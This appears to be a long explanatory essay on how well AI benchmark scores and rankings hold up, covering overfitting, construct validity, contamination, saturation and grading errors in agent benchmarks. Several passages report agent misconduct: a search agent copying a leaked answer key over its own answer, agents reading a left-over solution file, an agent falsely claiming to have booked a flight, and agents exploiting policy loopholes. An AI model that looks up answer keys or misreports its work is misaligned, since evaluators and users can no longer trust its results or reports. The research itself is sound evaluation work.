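By this formula, models with 70% and 80% on the old images get 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so a 10-point lead grows to 11. Overfitting should have shrunk the lead, because later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old images and should have lost more on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, the slope was steeper, at 1.69. Recht and colleagues admit that they can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score on the old images by the same number of points, but that wouldn't change the ranking.

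Most of the drop seems to come from slightly harder pictures. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same pool, all correctly labelled. In one version, crowdworkers had selected the average image 93% of the time, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. In the version used for the main result, that rate was 73%, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original.

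Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that even this version had not matched the original as well as it seemed. A selection rate based on a few workers is noisy, and an image included because its count happened to be high tends to be harder than that count suggests. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

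Miller and colleagues did the same for SQuAD, using new questions on new Wikipedia articles. F1 scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average. They then repeated the procedure with text from other sources.

| Source of the new paragraphs | Average loss, models (F1 points) | Average loss, people (F1 points) | Variation between models that the old score explains |
|---|---|---|---|
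| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 90% |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 89% |

The last column gives the R² of a straight-line fit, which was 99% for the new Wikipedia questions. Models that scored higher on SQuAD still usually scored higher on product reviews, but their SQuAD scores predicted their ranking less reliably there and were a poor predictor of their actual scores.

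A rebuilt test never quite matches the original, so these studies have to separate overfitting from a change in difficulty. Kaggle offers a cleaner experiment. It randomly splits each test set into a public part, which it uses to show competitors their scores during the contest, and a private part, which it uses only for the final result. If competitors overfit, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

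Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The largest contest scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and the two scores still agreed closely. Of 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps, and each of those had a fault in its test data. One had a public test set of only 90 items, and another had recordings from seven people. The best entries had more gaps than chance would produce, but most were smaller than one percentage point.

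Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting. SQuAD and MMLU are about that size or larger, but HumanEval has 164 problems and SWE-bench Verified has 500. The reassuring results from Kaggle may therefore not extend to the small benchmarks common for code and agents. Roelofs and colleagues also chose not to study changes in rank. When many competitors have nearly equal scores, a little noise can move one of them many places without any overfitting.

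Two studies of language models also suggest that rankings are fairly stable, though neither involves a rebuilt test. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), paraphrased questions exposed weaknesses in the models but left their order largely intact. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark on materials research, GPT-6-Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of 10,000 resamplings of the problems. Resampling shows that the lead doesn't depend on a few favorable problems, but it can't show how the models would do on other kinds of problems.

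### Why an order can survive when the scores do not

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, which they stress is not meant as the true explanation. Each AI model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take σ = 1 and two models with skills of 1 and 1.5. If μ is 0, they score 76% and 86%. If the images get harder and μ rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 76%. Both scores fall by at least 10 points, but the order can't change, because Φ always rises with s.

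The result assumes that one number can describe a model's skill. A model that is better than its rival at recognizing animals but worse at vehicles could overtake it if the new test had more animals. Image classifiers fit this assumption closely enough for their rankings to hold, perhaps because they resemble one another. Recht and colleagues observed that many of them made the same mistakes on CIFAR-10.

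Random mistakes in the stored answers also distort scores more than rankings. If a fraction e of the answers to yes-or-no questions is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a scores a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With 10% wrong answers, models with true accuracies of 80% and 75% score 74% and 70%. Both scores are too low and the gap is smaller, but the better model is still ahead. More questions can make up for the smaller gap. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect just one label per item. Mistakes that favour one model over another, however, could change the ranking.

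Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested the stability of rankings more severely with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it. They retrained the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on the new images. Absolute accuracy changed, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order. In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems under the same title as his book, Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific contribution of benchmarks.

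Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same training data. Nobody can do that with finished language models, which have learned from large and mostly undisclosed parts of the web. Hardt compares them to students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees, so the weaker student may get the higher mark. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that benchmarks often rank language models differently, even when they are meant to test similar skills. The rankings agreed much more closely when every model first received the same extra training for each benchmark. But this method measures a model's potential, and someone choosing a model to use as it is may care more about the original ranking.

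Models can also be trained on the test questions themselves. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrated this by training a small model on public test questions. It scored 95.2% on MMLU, while the leader of an established leaderboard had 80.9%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found leaked questions in models that companies had released. It let four models keep writing after they had answered a question, and counted how many other test questions they reproduced word for word, answers included. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average over 20 benchmarks, 85.2, but fell to last place with 68.6 when it got no credit for the questions it could recite.

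The corrected ranking may be wrong, since the model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them, but the model's original first place can't be trusted either. Leaked questions can also affect models less evenly than ordinary reuse does. They raised one model's average by up to 16.6 points and another's by no more than 1.3, whereas years of tuning against ImageNet's images affected its models similarly.

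### The argument for scoring agents the same way

An agent leaderboard with one score per entry gets its credibility from this record. The argument for such a leaderboard has five premises, and static tests met some of them much better than others.

1. **A program can check the result of a task as it can check an answer.** Static tests did well here. Their stored answers contain mistakes, but a ranking can tolerate a fair number of them if they are random.

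2. **The score belongs to the model named beside it.** This was nearly true of SQuAD, where developers uploaded the whole system that answered the questions. It is less true of language models, whose scores also depend on the prompt and on how much similar material they saw in training.

3. **One run stands for many.** An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so a second run adds nothing. The uncertainty comes from the choice of pictures, and 10,000 of them keep it to about one point. HumanEval was an exception, because Codex's answers varied from one attempt to the next.

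4. **An average keeps the differences that matter.** On a single task such as ImageNet, the average ranked models in an order that held up elsewhere. Mixtures of tasks did worse, as the outsized effect of WNLI on the GLUE score showed.

5. **The score stands for an ability people care about.** This question of construct validity is where static tests were weakest. A better SQuAD score usually did mean better answers about product reviews. But the models lost almost six times as many points as people did when the text changed from Wikipedia to Amazon, so a model that equalled people on the benchmark was still a much worse reader of reviews.

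## What critics say a score on fixed questions fails to show

Critics make three complaints about benchmark scores. The test may not measure the ability it is named for, the model may have seen the questions before, or the best models may score too close together for the test to separate them. Each problem needs its own remedy, because writing new questions and keeping them secret doesn't ensure that they measure the right ability, and questions that do measure it can still leak or become too easy.

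### Shortcuts to the right answer

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested whether SQuAD models relied on matching words by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence is about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading model answered "John Elway" before the change and "Jeff Dean" after it.

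A program drafted these sentences. It replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, invented an answer of the right type and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. This left up to five sentences per question, and each model's score used the one that lowered its F1 the most. The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

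People also lost 13 points on this version, but mostly because everyone makes occasional mistakes and the method keeps the worst result from several tries. When Jia and Liang instead added one sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points, while the model that had wrongly answered "Jeff Dean" lost 33.

New Wikipedia questions left the order of SQuAD models almost unchanged, but adding misleading sentences reshuffled it. The second-best of the 16 models dropped to tenth place, and the seventh-best came first. A SQuAD ranking therefore predicted results on similar questions well, but was a poor guide to which model would resist a distraction.

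Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects that researchers kept citing the 2017 study's result as if it described current models. The best model in that study scored 81 on ordinary questions and 39 on the hardest version. XLNet, from 2019, scored 89 and 69, about half the earlier error rate on the hardest version. The objection is fair, although XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the hardest version than on ordinary questions.

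MNLI, the GLUE task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, has a different shortcut. The task should require both sentences, but a system can often answer correctly from the second alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It got about 53% of MNLI right, and 67% of SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. Always giving the most common answer gets about 35%.

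The clues come from the way crowdworkers wrote the second sentences. A worker might have to write one sentence of each type for "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". It is easy to contradict that sentence by adding "not", or to write something possible but unproven by adding a motive, such as the woman wanting to provide for her family. Words like "nobody" therefore came to signal a contradiction. So did "cat" in SNLI, probably because so many of its first sentences describe pictures of dogs.

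Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into those the one-sentence classifier got right and those it got wrong. In SNLI, the best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap shows that the model's overall score depended a lot on the clues. But the model did not use only the classifier's clues, because it would then have scored zero on the second group.

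Such a dataset is hard to clean up afterwards. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word appears mostly in the other two types and becomes a new clue. Having a language model write the questions doesn't help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only one sentence of each pair also did well on data from language models.

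### Can any dataset test a general ability?

These studies bear on construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to judge tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality. The shortcuts in SQuAD and MNLI are faults in particular datasets. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, that no dataset can be a valid test of an ability as general as "language understanding". Their title refers to a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, in arbitrary rooms such as one for carrots.

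They argue that such a test should draw its tasks from a theory of the ability, or at least from a systematic survey of it. The tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE were closer to a convenience sample. Colleagues proposed datasets they found interesting, and the organisers screened out those with licensing problems, awkward formats or little room for models to improve.

The next premise is that every dataset has a particular origin and a limited scope. GLUE covers only English. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. A larger dataset would not solve this for language, because understanding a text takes knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit. Raji and colleagues infer that a high GLUE score shows an ability to do the GLUE tasks, not general language understanding.

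Raji and colleagues also point to how people use the scores. Researchers treat the benchmark as a goal for the whole field, and companies put the results in their marketing. Microsoft, for instance, called DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score a milestone "toward general AI". Raji and colleagues conclude that adding tasks won't make such a benchmark complete. They want benchmarks to test concrete, narrow tasks, as the common task method first did. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as audits and error analysis.

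The premise about limited scope is weaker than it looks. A poll of a thousand people can describe a whole country because pollsters know who belongs to the population and can draw a random sample from it. Nobody has a list of the tasks that make up language understanding, so benchmark organisers can't draw a random sample of them. The argument therefore rests mostly on the premise about how organisers choose tasks. The argument applies much less to a narrow ability whose range someone could describe, such as answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

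A few months earlier, Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, had argued that researchers can repair static benchmarks. They agree that the existing ones were broken and set four conditions for a good one:

- A good score should imply good performance on the task across the whole domain.
- The stored answers should be correct and unambiguous.
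- The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter.
- It should expose harmful social biases rather than reward them.

Bowman and Dahl say that no benchmark for a hard and broad language task met all four of their conditions. They also know of no simple test for the first condition, and every common source of questions has a drawback. Experts tend to write about phenomena that experts already study, crowdworkers produce many easy and repetitive questions, and naturally occurring text often tests factual knowledge more than language. Bowman and Dahl are closer to Raji and colleagues than they appear, because they want each benchmark to specify its task, variety of language and subject area. They are defending well-defined static tests, which Raji and colleagues don't object to.

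The condition about size becomes harder to meet as models improve, because smaller gains take more questions to detect. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand questions are enough to detect the first improvement, and that the second takes about a hundred times as many. The usual formula for two independent samples gives a factor of only about 12, but even that would mean tens of thousands of questions with almost no mistakes in the answer key.

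### What 445 benchmarks report about themselves

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark developers address construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each paper.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
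|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Takes at least some questions from whatever was easily available | 27.0% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compares results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions concern abilities whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Easily available questions can also mislead in ways that are not obvious. AIME, a US mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

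Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, as their worked example. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. Its developers also presented it as a probe of reasoning, which is harder to support because a wrong answer may come from misreading the problem or from an arithmetic slip. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such component skills separately. This matters more for broader abilities, and 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed measure something with several components. One example is "agentic capabilities", which includes recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right format.

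The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. The 16.0% figure is probably among the most reliable, since it's easier to tell whether a paper reports a statistical test than whether its definition is contested.

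### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions or their answers reach a model, either in training or during the test. This can happen without developers intending it, because people copy popular benchmarks to code repositories, forums and revision sites, and developers then collect those pages as training data.

With access to the training data, a developer can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This finds exact copies and misses reworded ones, as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes. Outsiders rarely have access to the data, so they look for signs of memory in the model itself:

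- **Probability.** A model tends to give a text it has memorised an unusually high probability. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), this signal is often weak in modern models, where the values for seen and unseen texts overlap.
- **Missing options.** The tester hides one wrong option of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Nobody can work out the exact wording of a wrong option, so a match suggests memory. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed far fewer options on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.
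- **Added context.** A method called CoDeC, which *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses, puts other examples from the same dataset before a question. On unseen material the examples usually make the model more confident. On memorised material they disturb its recall and make it less confident. The contamination score is the share of questions on which confidence falls.

None of these signs shows how much a leak raised the score. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, classed 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions as contaminated and estimated that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject area. The results for single subjects are much less certain, because a sample of 513 across 57 subjects averages only nine questions per subject. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, which may be just six questions out of nine.

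A more direct method is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. Annotators wrote problems without help from language models, and the 1,205 that passed every check became GSM1k. The checks covered the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answers.

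The new problems seem to have closely matched the old ones from GSM8K. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

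Some newer models did worse on new problems than on the original GSM8K questions, by up to 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Models with larger losses also tended to assign the original questions a higher probability. This suggests that memorization caused part of the loss, although the relationship explains only about a third of the variation between models.

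A contaminated model could still reason. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that the strongest models did well only because their developers had filtered the training data better. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just its largest model. A strong enough model can probably solve school arithmetic whether or not it has seen the questions. This may not hold for harder tests, where memorized answers would help even strong models more.

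### Answers an agent can look up

An agent with a web browser can find a benchmark's answers during the test, even if its model never saw them in training. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on benchmarks including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. On about 3.4% of those questions, the agents came across a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, noticed that the copy gave a different one, and submitted the copy's answer.

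To measure the effect of the leak, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the total score would fall by only about half a point. The leak also helped some systems and not their competitors, because agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page. Blocking Hugging Face does not fully prevent leaks, because other pages carry the same questions.

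Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found many more leaks in medical benchmarks, which draw on exam questions that revision websites reprint. Their main test subject, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent, found the answer online for almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams. It scored 72.5% with web search turned off and 87.3% with it on. If it would have got 72.5% of the leaked questions right without the leaks, they account for about 6 points of the 15-point gain, and the rest could come from legitimate research.

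The headline estimate in the same study, that leaks raise scores by up to 4%, is less convincing. It seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 where its searches found nothing related to a benchmark. With so few questions, chance could produce that gap, and the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149. The comparison also assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedQA, another exam set, the agent scored higher on questions where its searches found no benchmark-related material, perhaps because it searches more on harder questions. The blocking experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this problem by using the same questions twice.

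Agents can find answers without visiting a copy of the benchmark. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, found that agents working on real software bugs had looked up later versions of the software that already contained the fix. In another test, the evaluators had accidentally left a solution in a file that the agent could read. CAISI found few successful cases, but this kind of leak can affect even a benchmark that is newer than the model. Checking the model's training date, which is enough for static questions, therefore doesn't rule it out.

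Agents are often used to look things up. A research agent does its job when it finds a fact in a medical journal but not when it finds the exam's answer key, though its final answer may be the same in both cases. An evaluator can tell them apart only by reading the agent's trajectory or by controlling which pages it can reach. This problem does not arise in a static test with no web access.

### Scores too close to separate

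A saturated benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores differ by no more than the margin of error and are close to the highest that seems attainable. They use "stagnation" for cases where the top models are level but still score low, because a new kind of model may yet pull ahead.

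Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the uncertainty, the index falls towards 0. For a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, SE is 0.044, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or higher as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

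The count depends heavily on the index's choice to divide by √n, where ordinary statistics would divide by n. This stops a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it means that the 10,000 questions in the example count as only 100. With the ordinary formula, R would be 4.5 and the index practically zero, so the same benchmark would look far from saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues tried that formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order changed little. The data therefore support the ranking of benchmarks by saturation better than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

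They also compared the benchmarks by design:

| Feature | Result | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| More questions | Less saturation | Partly built in, because n is in the formula |
| Greater age | More saturation: 42.9% of benchmarks up to two years old, 54.5% of those over five | Consistent, but not statistically significant in the simple comparison |
| Written or selected by experts | Less saturation at similar ages | Suggestive, since age still differs between the groups |
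| Private test questions | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 were private |
| Free answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference | Fairly even groups, 31 and 28, of similar age |
| Several languages | No clear difference once age is considered | The multilingual benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |

Expert work may delay saturation, but scores on expert-made tests can still rise quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and scores rose several-fold within a year. Akhtar and colleagues name the ARC-AGI puzzles as an expert-made test that had lasted. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, but the best scores were far higher by early 2026.

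If a test is valid and its questions have not leaked, saturation means that models can now do the task and the test has served its purpose. But scores can also bunch together for other reasons, such as too few questions or mistakes in the grading. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 partly because the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions. A leaderboard looks much the same in either case, so readers can't tell from the scores alone whether models can do the task or the test is flawed.

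### Private, refreshed and adversarial tests

A private test protects against leaks only while it stays private, which is hard to ensure. Zhang and colleagues at first kept GSM1k unpublished, but to test a company's model they had to send the questions to that company's servers and trust it not to train on them. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), restricted benchmarks can also leak indirectly, for example when a new model learns from the outputs of one that has seen them. A private test may also saturate as fast as a public one, because secrecy does not stop models from improving. The study by Akhtar and colleagues includes only four private benchmarks, too few to settle the question, but there is no obvious reason to expect private tests to saturate more slowly.

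Refreshing the questions helps against both leaks into training data and answers already posted online. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a version built from facts less than 90 days old. The Decoder reports that without web access every model scored below 2% on it, so the models could answer almost none of its questions from memory. With web access they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. People took about as long on both tests and solved a similar number of tasks, which suggests that the new questions weren't simply harder. On BrowseComp, agents had often been using the web to confirm what they had learned in training.

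If the questions are refreshed, two systems tested in different months answer different questions, so their scores can't be compared as precisely as scores on a shared set. An evaluator can restore that precision by running old and new systems together on each new set, as long as the old systems are still available. This adds to the cost of each refresh, and agent runs are already expensive.

Adversarial collection is meant to keep a test hard. On *Dynabench* (2021), a platform for such tests, people write questions for a model to answer live and try to find ones it gets wrong. When the model improves, the next round of questions should become harder, but the questions also become harder to write. In the later rounds of one such dataset, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowdworkers produced a valid question that fooled the model.

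Bowman and Dahl object that a test built from a target model's mistakes can reward another model for being different instead of better. Suppose models A and B each get 90% of ordinary questions right but miss different ones. A would score 0% and B 100% on a test made only of A's mistakes. The method also leaves out every skill the target model has already mastered, so a later model could lose one of those skills without losing any points. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* adds that question writers may focus on a few of the target model's weaknesses, and that rare cases can dominate the test.

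Bowman argues that a low score on an adversarial test is weak evidence of how good a model is overall. As long as a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect enough of them for a test on which it scores zero. The same is true of a careful person, who will sometimes disagree with the majority answer on an ambiguous question. Adversarial questions can still help find weaknesses, and Bowman and Dahl suggest using them in occasional competitions, with an ordinary benchmark for the frequent measurements in between.

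## How the correct result of a task is checked, and how often the check is wrong

The argument for agent leaderboards assumes that a program can check the result of a task as it can check an answer. The program can credit an attempt that failed (a wrong pass) or reject one that succeeded (a wrong fail). Static benchmarks have both kinds of error, so agent benchmarks don't have to be perfect to match them.

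### Errors in static answer keys

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators checked part of MMLU by hand, looking up each question's original source where they could find it and recording what kind of error, if any, the question contained. The annotated subset, called MMLU-Redux, had too many errors to ignore. Correcting them automatically proved hard, even when the kind of error was already marked.

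Even a small share of errors in a benchmark's answer key matters near the top of the scale. If 5% of the stored answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, and a model that scores 90% may have lost half of the missing 10 points because of those errors.

HumanEval's tests mostly err by accepting wrong code, because about eight tests per problem can easily miss a mistake. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates more tests. A language model writes some new inputs, a program varies them to produce many more, and the reference solution supplies the right output for each. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025) says the extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many tests as the original, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports about 764 added tests per problem.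 The new tests exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the old ones.

If a bug shows up on 1% of inputs, eight random tests miss it 92% of the time, while 764 miss it about once in 2,000 times. But the choice of inputs matters more than the number of tests. EvalPlus's reduced test set is 47 times smaller, with about 16 tests per problem, yet it catches nearly as many errors as the full set. Sixteen random tests would still miss that bug 85% of the time, so a few well-chosen inputs must catch most of the errors.

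EvalPlus can do this because HumanEval's functions are small and a reference solution gives the right output for any input. Agent tasks rarely have such a reference solution.

### Five ways to check an agent's work

| Check | Example | What the grader looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | SWE-bench | How the changed code behaves on tests the agent never saw |
| Database comparison | τ-bench | Whether the final records match the expected ones |
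| Inspection script | OSWorld, WebArena | Chosen files, settings, pages or server records |
| Answer matching | GAIA | A short final answer |
| Model judge | Support conversations, research reports | The trajectory or the finished product, against a list of criteria |

SWE-bench takes its tasks and tests from the history of real projects. When developers fix a bug, they usually add tests in the same change. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place, so they show whether the bug is gone. Others pass both before and after the fix, and show whether a fix has broken anything else. The agent doesn't see the tests. When it finishes, the evaluators apply its changes and run both groups. A small program called a parser then reads the results from the log. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

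In OSWorld, the agent operates a whole desktop on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and a script written for the task then inspects the resulting state of the machine. WebArena's scripts check the web address, the page and, for tasks that change data, the server's own records. Anthropic explains that WebArena checks that an order exists because a confirmation page alone doesn't prove it. Likewise, the agent that claimed to have booked the flight had not made a reservation. Answer matching doesn't need to check the state for questions like GAIA's, because the answer is all the user wanted.

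A model judge is a language model that grades the work against written criteria, called a rubric. Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund request includes whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Anthropic recommends grading each criterion separately, letting the judge reply "Unknown", and comparing its grades with those of human experts. Evaluators can also combine a model judge with other checks. In the refund example, a program confirms that the refund went through and was no more than $100.

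### One airline request, checked

The τ-bench customer described earlier wants to change the flight on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. After that, it may cancel a basic economy ticket only if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if the customer bought insurance and has a health or weather reason.

The benchmark sets the current time to 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Two customers could make this request, one who booked that morning and another who booked a week earlier, has no insurance and has simply changed plans.

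For the first customer, a good agent looks up the reservation and explains that it can't change the ticket but can cancel it and book another. It searches for flights, lists the details and waits for a "yes", which the policy requires before any change to the database. It then makes two calls that change the database, one to cancel and one to book.

The task's authors have stored the calls that a correct agent would make, and these determine the expected database. Yao and colleagues define the verdict as

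r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the task asks for, such as a price. If either is 0, the agent fails.

The policy allows nothing that would help the second customer, so the expected database is the same as the starting one. The table shows the result of the check for different agents, assuming that neither task requires the reply to include particular information.

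| What the agent does | Customer who booked that morning | Customer who booked a week ago |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the rule, gets a "yes", cancels and rebooks | Pass | Fail |
| Explains the rule and refuses | Fail | Pass |
| Changes the flight on the old ticket | Fail | Fail |
| Cancels and rebooks without getting a "yes" | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
| Claims to have changed the flight but calls no tool | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
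| Does nothing | Fail | Pass (wrong) |

The check catches the agent that changes the old ticket. The booking tool doesn't enforce the rule against this, so the call succeeds, but the resulting database doesn't match the expected one. Because the check compares the whole database, it also catches an extra charge or a second cancellation.

Comparing databases can't show whether the customer said "yes", because the database doesn't record consent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a full reward may be necessary for success but not sufficient. The comparison also protects against false claims only when the database should have changed, because otherwise an honest refusal and a false promise leave identical records.

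Graders can give an agent credit for work it has not done. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks are impossible by design, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than GPT-4o's 35.2%. GPT-4o scored 61.2% on the retail tasks, of which only 6% are impossible. The 38% resembles the 25% that guessing earns on MMLU, but an evaluator can't simply subtract it, because an agent that tries to help can make a forbidden change and lose points that an idle agent keeps. Running an idle agent takes almost no effort and would have revealed the problem before release.

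The check can also fail a correct attempt, because it accepts only one final database. If the simulated customer's instructions don't name a payment method, the customer may choose a different one in each run, and a valid booking then won't match the expected database. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until they could find no ambiguity, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for suspicious failures. Even so, four of the 40 failed GPT-4o attempts they read came from typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they then fixed.

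The check on a fully specified task can also reject an answer that is better than the stored one. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy and getting the customer a better result than the stored one. A full reward is therefore not always necessary for success either, at least from the customer's point of view, though the airline might not consider the result a success.

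The database check depends on the tools as well. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that a score depends on them however the benchmark defines the correct result. If a tool doesn't work as described, the agent may do everything right and still leave the wrong records in the database.

### Wrong passes

Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist around their two conditions for a meaningful score and added a part on whether developers report a benchmark's weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their checks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

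The size of the error varied widely. WebArena overestimated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. KernelBench, which tests whether a system can write fast code for graphics chips, overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Its tests used random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout, so programs that would fail on other layouts passed. HumanEval had the same weakness, but adding more random tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped KernelBench.

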